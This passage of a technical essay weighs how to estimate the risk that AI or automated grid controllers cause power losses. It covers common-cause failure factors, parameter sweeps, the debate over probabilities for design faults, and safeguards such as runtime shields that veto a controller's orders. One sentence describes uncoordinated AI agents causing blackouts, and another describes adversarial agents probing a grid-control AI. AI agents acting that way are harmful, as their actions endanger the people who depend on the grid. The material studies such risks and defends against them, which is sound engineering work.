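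If the sites can have different values of p, the ranking of A and B no longer holds, because a well-trained controller at A could make up for a high β. Running the ten batteries on five unrelated controllers, with two batteries on each, would still reduce the average loss at A for any p and β above zero. No shared cause could then remove more than 100 MW, and at p = 1% and β = 0.9 the average loss would fall from 3.6 MW to about 0.1 MW. However, Bhardwaj and colleagues' result suggests that using different brands is not enough to ensure that the controllers are unrelated.

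The New York ranking of relays also reflected each relay's place in the network, but Thorp and Wang computed it with one set of values. Repeating the calculation over a range of values would show which relays stay near the top.

Much of the sweep needs no extra simulation, because the program can store each path once and recompute its probability for any p. A path with two failures and two holds, for example, becomes about 80 times as likely when p rises from 0.01 to 0.1. The same approach works for β, with a different formula, but changing the relay's wrong action or its duration changes the power flows and requires new runs. The modeller should also run the path search at the highest value of p in the range, because a program that drops paths with a small expected loss, as Thorp and Wang's did, would otherwise discard some that matter at that end.

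Sweeps can distinguish unknowns that matter from ones that don't. *Towards Probabilistic Dynamic Security Assessment and Enhancement of Large Power Systems* (2025) ran five simulations of each scenario in which protection parameters might matter, changing the parameters but keeping the operating conditions fixed so that the effects of the two could be told apart. In 408 of the 834 scenarios, the consequences depended on the parameters drawn. In the others, the order of events changed but the outcome did not.

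*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) applied a version of the beta factor to three language models that read chemical hazard data and voted on the answer. Increasing the shared part of the failures from zero to the maximum that the best model's failure rate allowed raised the upper estimate of the system's failure probability only from 6.1% to 7.1%. Increasing the failure rate of the voting step from 0 to 10% raised it to 15.5%. Shared causes mattered little here because the best model rarely failed, so the three models could have few failures in common. Ten copies of one controller can have many failures in common, so shared causes matter more for them.

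### The objection that invented numbers give false precision

Many engineers distrust probabilities for design faults altogether. Littlewood and Strigini report that some practitioners they respect consider such figures infeasible and a "dangerous temptation for self-delusion". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes guidance that excludes methods of predicting reliability from development data because their results do not deserve confidence. Chen and colleagues arrived at their figure of 0.01 loosely, which gives some support to this view.

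Littlewood and Strigini reply that critics who recommend better engineering practices are also making a claim about probability, because they claim that those practices make accidents less likely. They add that an honest calculation may show little reason for confidence, and they consider this a benefit of the method. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, shows that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case but doubts that they can in every case. He also warns that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

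That dispute is about whether a number can be used to certify a system as safe. The sweep compares designs or locations, so it does not need such a certification. Leaving the controllers out still means inventing a number. Planners whose models before 2016 contained no inverter trips were in effect assuming that trips had a probability of zero, and a modeller who multiplies separate probabilities is assuming β = 0.

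Part of the objection still stands, because the ranges are also a matter of judgement. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that if analysts fit the wrong model of dependence to test results, extra data narrows the error bars around the wrong value until they no longer contain the true one. A sweep also covers only the kinds of failure that the modeller has included. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes a scenario in which AI agents manage local loads and forecasts well, but their uncoordinated actions destabilize the grid and cause blackouts. No single agent fails in this scenario, so a model that simulates only individual failures would miss it.

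The objection therefore rules out using the method to forecast, for instance, how many years will pass between 300 MW losses. It is much weaker against a conclusion like the one about site C, which depends on the size of the equipment and the grid's margin, not on any probability.

### Alternatives to a failure probability

If the owner will supply the real controller, running it inside the simulation removes the need to guess its response, at least in states the simulator can produce. Recent studies of cascades do this with controllers that the researchers trained themselves. Meng, Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Multi-Stage Cascading Failure Mitigation*, built a simulation environment and trained a controller in it to stop cascades with several stages. *Counterfactual Action-Conditioned Graph Prediction for Cascading-Failure Mitigation in Power Systems*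 (2026) uses a trained network to predict line outages and automatic trips five steps ahead for each permitted action, then carries out the best action and observes the result. Cascades were substantially rarer than when the operator did nothing, but that comparison does not show how often the controller would start or worsen one. Both studies treat the controller only as a remedy for cascades.

A simulation can search for the controller's worst behaviour. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) pairs a grid-control AI with agents that perturb it and maps the parts of a 14-bus grid where it is most vulnerable. Such a search can prove that a failure exists but doesn't give its probability, and finding nothing does not prove that the controller is safe.

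Engineers can bound what a controller with unknown failures could do by limiting how much power it may move, or by letting a separate program veto its orders, as in the runtime shield that Malik describes. A tight limit also restricts what the controller can do to stop a cascade. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) shows why such a second line of defence is worth having even when the first safety argument looks strong. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of an accident at one in ten million per use, but there is a 10% chance that the analysis is wrong and the true figure is one in 100. The overall risk is then about one in 1,000. If a separate limit guarantees a risk no higher than one in 10,000 even when the analysis is wrong, the overall risk falls to about one in 100,000.
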